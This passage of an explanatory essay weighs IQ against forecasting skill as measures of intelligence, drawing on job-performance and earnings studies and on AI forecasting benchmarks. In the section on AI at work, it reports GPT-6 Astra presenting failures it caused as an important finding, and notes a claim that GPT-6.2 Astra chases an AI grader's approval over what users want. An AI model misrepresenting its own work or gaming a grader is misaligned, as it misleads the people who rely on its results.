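In 2026, some firms reported profits much larger than any in these experiments. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting founders at a prediction-market conference. One said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that his firm was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises. Alexander believes them but says the stock-market result could be luck.

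The first claim is more plausible than it sounds. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. At the cautious gambler's growth rate of 2% a bet, that takes around 545 bets, or two or three a day for seven months. Growth would be hardest near the end, when a 20% stake is $400,000 and would probably move the price of many contracts. An AI with a modest advantage and a sensible staking rule could therefore produce most of such a record, but if it staked 50% each time, it would typically lose almost everything despite having the same advantage.

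Luck is another possible explanation. Without borrowing, nobody making a series of fair bets has more than a 35 in 2 million chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. One firm named in advance would be very unlikely to succeed, but if all 1.72 million accounts in the Polymarket study had tried, about 30 could have succeeded by luck alone, and those are the ones we would hear about. Such stories are easy to find because profits are concentrated. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites an estimate that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users take 76.5% of the profits. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of all accounts in the 2026 midterm markets lost money.

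Luck is especially hard to rule out in bets on long shots. According to the University of Chicago page on Prophet Arena, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance when the market price implied 11%, and earned nine times its stake when Toronto won. Even if the market was right, such a bet would win about one time in nine. Distinguishing a true return of 10% from zero with reasonable confidence takes about 400 bets at even odds, but more than 3,200 for contracts priced at 11 cents.

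The firms also decide what to publish. *Prediction Market Betting*, a page by Lightning Rod, which sells AI forecasting, reports a Brier score of 0.199 for the company's model on 251 Polymarket questions, against 0.207 for GPT-5, and a simulated trading profit. Profits made with real money are better evidence. The second founder told Alexander of beating two prediction markets and the stock market, which would be harder to explain by luck than one winning account. Even so, outsiders would need to see every account a firm has opened, including the ones that lost money, before they could say how much of the profit came from better forecasts.

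## Which better explains real-world achievement, IQ or forecasting skill?

Trading is an unusually direct test of foresight, but few people make a living from it. For about a century, psychologists have studied how IQ relates to success at school, at work and in science. Hardly anyone has done the same for forecasting records, so there is far more evidence about IQ.

### Job performance

For more than two decades, the usual figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses only data from this century, puts it at 0.22.

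| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance | Of 100 people in the top half on the test, number in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67 |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60 |
| This century only | 0.22 | 5% | 57 |

If the correlation of 0.31 is right, differences in IQ account for about 10% of the variance in job performance (0.31 squared), which leaves 90% for everything else, such as diligence, experience and getting on with colleagues. Employers can still gain a lot from selecting on test scores. If a firm hires the top tenth of applicants by score, its average hire will perform about 0.54 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and better than roughly 70% of all applicants.

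The gap between 0.51 and 0.31 comes mostly from Hunter's correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues' 0.31 is already corrected for noise in supervisors' ratings, which they assumed have a reliability of 0.60, so it implies a raw correlation of about 0.24 (0.24 / √0.60 ≈ 0.31). Hunter also corrected for range restriction because he estimated that the test scores of people in a job had a standard deviation only 0.67 times that of the whole working population. With the formula used earlier for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, u is 1 / 0.67, or 1.49, and the correlation rises from 0.31 to about 0.44. Part of the remaining gap arises because Schmidt and Hunter's figure covers only jobs of medium complexity.

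Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that this correction is too large. In some studies, a firm tests applicants, hires some of them and later checks how they perform, and the people it hires can have a much narrower range of scores than the people who applied. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested people who already worked at the firm and had almost never got the job through that test. Earlier researchers had estimated the narrowing from studies of applicants and applied it to every study.

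The difference can be large. If a firm hires the top tenth of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of the hires' scores is about 41% of the applicants'. If it hires the top tenth by interview, and interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores, the figure is 89%, so little correction is needed.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much the range of scores should have narrowed without checking how much it did. Most of the data came from a US Employment Service test battery whose manual lists the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had used those figures. Workers' scores can also bunch together for reasons other than hiring, for instance because people who struggle leave and people who excel get promoted.

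This is a good objection, at least for the older data. Ones and Viswesvaran accept that applicants for a particular job may vary about 10% less than the working population. With that adjustment, u is about 1.34 and the correlation is about 0.40, roughly halfway between the two sides' estimates.

The correction matters less for recent data. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of variance explained had fallen from 42.3% to 2.6%. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to rising education. Employers use degrees as a rough substitute for an ability test, so applicants for a given job are now more alike in ability. If that is right, ability may still strongly influence who can enter an occupation, while being of little use to an employer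 in predicting which applicant will do best. The dispute continues. Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025).

The result also depends heavily on how researchers measure performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that in a large US Army project, mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with soldiering proficiency. In the project's hands-on tests, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer filled in a checklist. Ratings also reflect months of effort and cooperation, as a long forecasting record does. This is one reason to think a track record could predict some things that IQ misses.

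### Income and status

In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, Strenze (2015) reports how well intelligence correlates with people's later position in society, based on his meta-analysis of longitudinal studies.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% |

Income is hard to predict. Its correlation with parents' income is also 0.20, and its correlation with a person's own level of education is only 0.29. The correlation with conscientiousness, a personality trait that employers value, is 0.07.

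Some of the correlation between intelligence and success must come from family background, since children of rich and educated parents have advantages in tests and in careers. But intelligence still predicts success when researchers control for parents' education, occupation and income, and family background still predicts it when they control for intelligence. Strenze adds that schools and employers may create part of the correlation by selecting people on test scores, though there is very little research on how large that effect is.

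*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their pay. Average ability rose strongly with pay until about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying they found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are more deserving than those who earn half as much.

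Very similar data from Finland show no plateau. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the military's cognitive test, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and the top 1% averaged the 80th. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found much the same in Norway. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners, although some high scorers earn very little.

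The steep rise at the top doesn't necessarily mean that ability matters more there. If ability and earnings both followed a bell curve and had a constant correlation of 0.4, the three Finnish averages would be about 60, 65 and 79, and the top 1% of earners would have an average IQ of about 116. So an average of 115 among Sweden's highest earners is not surprising in itself, but it is puzzling that Swedes who earned less averaged as much. Terviö could not explain the difference between the countries. It may arise because the Finnish figures include business income while the Swedish ones cover wages, and founders may take little of their income as wages.

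Terviö's correlation is higher than Strenze's (0.4 compared with 0.20) because he averaged each man's earnings over 11 years, which removes much of the noise of a single good or bad year, and ranked men only against others born in the same year. He also weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible. The Finnish army also gives conscripts a questionnaire with 218 yes-or-no questions on traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Its scores rise with earnings in nearly the same way as the cognitive scores, but the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.41, so intelligence is not the only personal quality linked to high earnings in Finland.

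A single IQ score also leaves out people's particular strengths. *More than General Intelligence* (Edwards and DeYoung, 2026) used two American surveys that followed nearly 19,000 people from their youth. *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* (Dolan, 2026) reports that specific abilities together were 30% to 57% as important as general intelligence in predicting education, income and job prestige. The pattern held between siblings raised in the same home.

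One of these specific abilities, which Edwards and DeYoung call "tech", was measured by tests of knowledge about cars, workshops and electronics. People who scored higher on it earned more in their early twenties but had less education and less prestigious jobs. General intelligence, by contrast, had a very small effect on income before 25, but the effect grew with age. A teenager who loves cars will learn about them, score well and perhaps become a mechanic, so the interest may explain both the score and the career. A forecasting record would raise the same problem, because people who enjoy following world affairs learn more about them and choose jobs that use that knowledge.

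### Exceptional accomplishment

The best evidence on exceptional accomplishment comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test, because ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish very able students from able ones. Researchers have followed several groups of high scorers into middle age.

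In 2016, Matthew Makel and colleagues, including two of the study's researchers, reported on a comparison group of 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University. All had scored as high as about 1 child in 10,000 does. By age 40, 9% held patents, 7.5% had university tenure and 37% had a doctorate, which only 1 or 2% of Americans have. Within the larger group of children in the top 1%, those with the highest mathematics scores later earned more science doctorates and patents than those who had barely qualified. This is strong evidence against the idea that extra ability stops helping above an IQ of about 120.

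Besides being more able than others, these children had parents or teachers who entered them for a university test at 12, and many took accelerated courses afterwards. Terviö cites a Finnish study of patents that avoids this problem because almost all young men took the same army test. About 7% of men with the highest score on its visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

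Even among the top scorers, 93% were not inventors, and figures like these can produce a very small correlation. Suppose that 5% of people get a top score, and that 7% of top scorers become inventors, compared with 1% of everyone else. The correlation between getting a top score and becoming an inventor is then 0.115, which explains 1.3% of the variance, even though top scorers are seven times as likely as everyone else to become inventors. A test that explains so little of the variance can't pick out the individuals who will succeed, but high and low scorers can still differ greatly in how often they succeed.

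### Taleb's attack on IQ

In a 2019 essay, *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle*, Nassim Taleb argued that IQ tests detect severe mental difficulties and otherwise mostly measure skill at taking tests. He claimed that most of the correlation between IQ and success comes from people at the bottom of the scale, and that everyone else's scores mean little.

A correlation can arise this way. Imagine that 5% of people have an IQ of 60 and earn nothing. The other 95% have IQs averaging 102, with a standard deviation of 13, and incomes averaging 100, with a standard deviation of 50. Within this larger group, IQ and income are unrelated. The correlation across the whole population is still 0.24, slightly more than Strenze found for income. Someone who saw only that number could wrongly conclude that a person with an IQ of 120 is likely to earn more than a person with an IQ of 100.

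In the Finnish data, however, average earnings rank rises almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of test scores, and slightly faster above that. Taleb also objects that a few enormous fortunes can distort any correlation with income or wealth. This is a serious problem for studies that use amounts of money, but Terviö found the same pattern using ranks, which limit the effect of any fortune, however large, to that of holding the top rank.

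Taleb's argument is much stronger when applied to individuals. In Finland, a man who scores higher on ability than 75% of people in the 10th percentile of earnings would score only slightly above the median among people in the 80th percentile of earnings. Many clever people are poor, and IQ does little to predict which individuals will be.

He also recommends measuring how well people do a task by having them do it. Recent evidence from personnel psychology mostly supports this recommendation. Among the methods that Sackett and colleagues compared, structured interviews (in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions) had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge reached 0.40, and work samples, where applicants do part of the job, reached 0.33. All three predicted performance better than general mental ability, though work samples did so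 only slightly. But employers can't give a work sample to school leavers who haven't learned the work, and Sackett and colleagues still regard mental ability as the best available predictor for jobs that begin with long and expensive training.

### What happens to good forecasters

No published study seems to have compared the earnings, promotions or discoveries of accurate forecasters with those of less accurate people over their careers. The nearest evidence in the studies discussed so far is that skilled traders profit on prediction markets and that people with high IQs estimate lifespans more accurately, but neither finding shows that a good Brier score is associated with a successful career.

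Studies of firms provide somewhat more direct evidence. In *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy* (2020), Mari Tanaka, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared Japanese companies' forecasts of national economic growth with the companies' later results. Profits were lower when forecasts were too high or too low, as one would expect if firms hire and invest based on their forecasts. But a company's forecast may come from a whole department rather than one person, and well-run companies may be better at both forecasting and making a profit.

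There is also evidence that less accurate forecasters can be more successful, at least among pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, scored experts' political forecasts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Journalists want confident stories, so a pundit who gives an event a 60% chance is less useful to them.

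There is therefore much better evidence that IQ predicts achievement, but we can't infer that forecasting skill would predict it less well. Forecasting skill should predict achievement at least slightly, because it correlates with IQ. If IQ correlates at 0.31 with job performance and at about 0.4 with forecasting skill, forecasting skill would correlate with job performance at 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.12, even if it had no other connection with work. Only a correlation clearly above that would show that good forecasters have something useful that IQ doesn't measure.

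### Musk's timelines and investments

Musk's own record fits poorly with his claim that prediction is the best measure of intelligence. His companies made reusable rockets routine and electric cars popular, yet only about 16% of his dated predictions came true on time in the count by Greenberg and M. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists his forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed, though the small tracker had settled only five forecasts in all.

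Perhaps people can achieve success on this scale without accurate forecasts. When Musk was wrong, it was usually about the date, and a late success can still be very valuable. If money now is worth 10% more than money a year from now, an investment that pays back twenty times its cost after five years is worth about 12 times its cost today. If the payoff takes ten years, it is still worth nearly 8 times the cost. A founder who is wrong by five years about the schedule but right that the product can work does far better than one who accurately predicts the date of something nobody wants. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and the company survived because it could pay for a fourth.

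Another explanation is that Musk never meant the public dates as sincere forecasts. An ambitious deadline may attract staff and investors and make engineers work faster, so a chief executive has reasons to announce one even while doubting it. On this reading, Musk's investments better reflect what he really predicted. After PayPal was sold in 2002, he put most of his money into rockets and electric cars when few others would.

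Musk's account of his own expectations gives that reading some support. He has said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla each about a 10% chance of success at the start. If so, investing in them made sense as long as success would pay more than ten times the stake. But the same beliefs score badly as forecasts, since a 10% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Two events are too few to show that the 10% was wrong, and Musk recalled the figure after he knew the result.

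Some of Musk's missed dates may have been sincere forecasts rather than salesmanship, and a company's success doesn't prove that its founder predicted it. A fair record of Musk's investments would include the bad ones, and a fair test of founders in general would include the many who took similar risks and went bankrupt. Private forecasts written before each decision would help show what the founders actually expected. Musk's case shows that people can achieve a great deal while publicly announcing dates that they miss, but we can't infer from it how accurate his private judgment is. He also has no published IQ score, so the case provides no evidence about IQ.

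### Does intelligence matter less for long-range strategy?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra cognitive ability helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They were discussing whether an AI could outmanoeuvre humanity, and concluded that an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over people than an AI chief executive would. Their reasoning also applies to differences between people.

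In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until they swamp a prediction. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely then extends the forecast by about 6.6 days, because an error takes 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Measuring it a hundred times as precisely adds only another 6.6 days. Beyond some point, even the best model does no better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman think that business and politics are similar. In their view, skill helps most with moderately difficult questions, and over long enough periods clever and ordinary strategists are both guessing.

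They cite Swedish army test scores by occupation as evidence. Doctors, lawyers and engineers score higher than chief executives and politicians, although the leaders make decisions with longer horizons and the executives earn more. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

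That standard is far too demanding. If leaders are the most successful 1 in 1,000 people and IQ correlates with success at 0.4, their average IQ would be about 120. For it to reach 145, the correlation would have to be about 0.89, higher than for almost anything in psychology. An average of 115 or 120 among chief executives is therefore compatible with intelligence being among the most important influences on who gets the job. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* that, within the same Swedish population, executives with higher cognitive ability tend to run larger companies and earn more, though the effect is not especially large.

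The comparison with weather also has limits. Weather varies around a stable climate, but technology and wealth have grown for centuries without levelling off, so someone who understands the trend may have an advantage that lasts decades. Strategists can also correct their plans as they go, and even a small advantage may decide a contest. A chief executive who notices mistakes a month before competitors do can therefore gain repeatedly from good short-range judgment.

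Barak and Edelman are still probably right that detailed plans for ten years ahead are rarely worth much, however clever the planner. But uncertainty about the distant future limits the usefulness of forecasting skill at least as much as that of IQ. Most tournament questions resolve within months, soon enough for current information to help predict the answer. Someone who excels at them may have little advantage in predicting which industries will be large in 2040.

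## What AI forecasters show about the rival measures

Following good forecasters through their careers would take decades, but researchers can give an AI system forecasting questions, puzzles and office work in the same month. AI systems are also more likely than people to be strong in one ability and weak in another. A language model may solve very hard mathematical problems yet fail to follow simple instructions, which is rare in people.

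### Keeping the answers secret

Testing a model on past events can overstate its forecasting skill. The model may have learned an election result in training, for example, or may find it through a web search if the election took place later. Live benchmarks avoid both problems by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. FutureX, the benchmark on which Grok 4's results prompted Musk's remark, collects new questions automatically and looks up the answers after the events.

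The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes two kinds of question on the institute's live benchmark. Software generates "dataset questions" from templates, using public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often concern one-off events.

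In FutureEval, the forecasting website Metaculus runs every major model with the same simple prompt and holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers. Hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus ranks a model only on forecasts from the model's first year, because models tend to get worse as their training data goes out of date. The model hasn't changed, so the decline shows that a forecasting score partly measures up-to-date knowledge.

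A bot can also copy a market's prices, which gives it the market's Brier score without any thinking. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices supplied with its questions. Copying can't explain good results on dataset questions, which have no market price. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these questions by May 2026, but the questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits machines.

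### How accurate AI forecasters are

In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored slightly below the superforecasters, but an equally accurate system would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters.

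Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives figures from a few months later. ForecastBench's index is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for someone who always says 50%. Harford's examples imply that

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so the index can be turned back into Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
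| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

Harford says that all of these are closer to a dart-throwing chimp than to perfection. But perfection, a score of 100, is impossible when events are uncertain. If every event on a list had an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who knew this would score only 60. The superforecasters' 68.9 could be close to the best anyone can do on such questions, or well short of it.

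The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and has promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is a good one, since teamwork and updating were among the strongest predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

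FutureEval's tournaments largely avoid these problems. The professionals answer the same questions as the bots at the same time, and they can see and discuss each other's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead in points is

100 × ln(professionals' probability for what happened / bots' probability for it).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The last column below shows the average lead converted into a typical forecast.

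| Season | Professionals' lead per question | If professionals gave the outcome 60%, bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 59.8% |

The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus later added numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which professionals tend to lead by more, so the widening gap between professionals and bots in early 2025 doesn't mean that the bots were getting worse.

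The summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in about 94 seasons out of 100. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and either team could be ahead by about 6. The result does rule out anything like the 20-point lead of a year earlier.

Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts therefore seems to help the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because each professional has already seen what the others think. Choosing the right bots also matters, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

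### The same kind of model at work

Epoch AI, the research group that produces the general index of AI capability, has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Epoch judged the results against the standards it applies to employees, and the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of them on average.

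Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee, so a score of 65% is less impressive than it sounds. The models may also have met mainly the easier standards. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

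*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next versions of the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people. Epoch is a single employer with its own tastes, so the gap between the two models might be smaller elsewhere.

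Results are similar across a wider range of work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, that an AI completes as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. The best system scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. Models are improving quickly at such work, but they still fail most of it.

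AI models' progress looks far more impressive on tasks that a computer can check. The evaluation group METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and now double about every 3.6 months.

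METR also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is closing here too, as METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. By contrast, the best systems have already saturated several versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles.

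These results come from different systems. The leading bots in FutureEval combine several models with research software, while Epoch tests individual models, some newer than those in the bots. The comparison therefore shows which abilities AI has developed fastest, but not how strongly forecasting skill and the ability to do work correlate across models.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo, with several colleagues, offers a way to describe such uneven results. Instead of averaging a system's scores, they plot its success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on everything up to some level and failure beyond it. To calculate it, they first work out

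spread = √[2 × (sum of difficulty × success rate) − capability²],

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. The three systems below have the same capability, but they differ greatly in generality.

| Difficulty | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Capability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.71 | 0.5 |

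All three complete half the tasks, so their ordinary averages are the same. An employer could give A any task below 2 without checking its work. C sometimes completes the hardest tasks, but the employer would have to check its work even on easy ones.

Users of recent models describe something closer to C. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind them in some important areas.

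METR's curves can be read the same way, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. If each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 67% of tasks that take a person 13.5 hours and about 89% of tasks that take 3.4 hours. A perfectly general model with the same horizon would complete all the tasks of both lengths.

However, how general a system looks depends on how difficulty is measured. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, while a designer can easily see that a chart is cluttered. If difficulty were based on how machines perform, people would look uneven too. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues found that the machines were more general than the people on one set of simple learning tasks whose difficulty didn't depend on human performance. Calling today's models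 "jagged" therefore partly means that their strengths differ from ours. That difference is still a practical problem for employers whose jobs were designed for people.

A forecasting tournament is a weak test of generality in this sense. Metaculus argues that its questions, which range from war to climate, require models to reason across many fields. The subjects vary, but the task is always to read about a well-defined question and give a probability. Entrants don't have to decide which questions are worth asking, which the designers and researchers at Epoch have to do all the time.

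### What each view should say about such a system

Anyone who agrees with Musk should say that the best AI forecasters are about as intelligent as the best human ones, and therefore more intelligent than most people. Models of the same generation can't do a research assistant's job, which is an obvious objection to this conclusion, but a defender of the prediction view can describe many of their mistakes at work as bad predictions. For example, GPT-6 Astra didn't predict that its limit would cut off other models' answers, and Fable 5.1 wrongly predicted how a reader would see its chart.

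This is a reasonable defence of the idea that intelligence is accurate prediction. Anyone who makes it must also accept that a tournament score is a poor measure of intelligence, because an AI can match professional forecasters on elections and oil prices while making bad predictions about its own experiment. Tjøstheim and Stephens could accept that, since they expect general intelligence to carry over to new situations. Musk's version is harder to defend, because it treats a forecasting record as the way to check whether an AI is intelligent.

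People who define intelligence as success in acting on the world see a tournament as one kind of environment among many, so they would give a tie with the professionals some weight, but not much. Legg and Hutter would rate a system that did fairly well at forecasting, design and research above one that excelled only at forecasting. AI systems can already make money from their forecasts in prediction markets, where the possible actions and their payoffs are known in advance, but they do worse at Epoch, where neither is known.

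A model can also do poorly at work because, like Chen's laundry robot, it steers well towards the wrong goal. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. But the models also prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that poor judgment is at least part of the problem, though a low score alone can't show how much of it.

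Defenders of mental tests needn't worry that two models tie on an index but differ by 17 points at work, because people with the same IQ also differ widely in job performance. If IQ correlates with job performance at 0.31, the average performance gap between two workers with identical scores is about 95% of the average gap between two workers picked at random.

People who rely on short intelligence tests should worry more that an AI can be excellent at solving puzzles but poor at understanding ordinary requests, since these tests are useful only where puzzle scores go along with other abilities. Similarly, an excellent Brier score is some evidence that a person is good at reasoning in general, because the two are correlated in people, but we can't assume the same correlation holds for an AI.

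### Scaffolding and fast reading

The AI systems that match superforecasters usually combine a language model with a "scaffold", software that determines what to look up, how often to query the model and how to combine its answers. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them and discards old or irrelevant results. It then collects forecasts from several models, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces a final probability.

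Much of this is good forecasting technique that people worked out and built in. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet argues, the result is weaker evidence of intelligence because some of the skill belongs to the engineers. But human forecasters also learn technique from others. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast better after a short course. FutureEval also combines the forecasts of its ten professionals.

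Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, and that prompting alone can't make a weaker model forecast as well as the best. If so, most of a system's accuracy comes from the model, and a plain model will match today's scaffolded systems fairly soon. ForecastBench shows a bigger difference. Its best specialised systems score almost 8 points above ordinary language models, a larger gap than the one between superforecasters and the public. Some of the specialised systems' lead may come from having current news.

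Scaffolding therefore makes an accurate forecast weaker evidence of the underlying language model's intelligence, but not of the whole system's. The whole system is what matters when choosing between forecasting services, but results like those from Metaculus's own bots, which all use the same prompt, are more useful for judging how capable the model is.

Fast reading is harder to set aside because it is one of the model's own abilities. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A system from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. A year before that essay, de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks it is close to their level. He also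 thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

If he is right, the same Brier score can be evidence of different abilities in a person and a machine. A person with a few hours per question has to choose what to read and estimate the rest, so consistent accuracy is good evidence of judgment. A machine that reads everything may need much less judgment. Metaculus found that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This fits the idea that broad reading helps, though better developers may also have added more sources.

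Similarly, in a Financial Times test cited by Good Judgment, an AI system that relied heavily on market-based indicators forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. Superforecasters did better than both. The sample is small, since there are only eight scheduled decisions a year. Gu and colleagues found that some models have been more accurate than prediction-market prices. Models that only copied those prices could not have done this.

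Fast reading may reduce an AI's need for judgment, but that doesn't necessarily make it less intelligent. IQ tests reward speed, and people don't lose points for reading quickly. Legg and Hutter consider only how well an agent does, whatever resources it uses. Chollet would divide skill by experience, but his formula doesn't settle how to count reading done for one question, which is different from years of practice. At most, the evidence shows that an AI's accuracy is a weaker sign than a person's that it would do well where there is little to read, such as when judging a new colleague or an untested product.

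De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Some of the accuracy in human tournament records may therefore come from machines, and a professional's record from 2026 is a less pure measure of that person's unaided ability than a record from 2012.

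## How forecasting track records could test the claims

Even when a forecaster uses no AI, their record reflects luck, effort and the difficulty of the questions as well as skill. Using such records to test claims about intelligence requires knowing how much of a good record is due to the forecaster's skill.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

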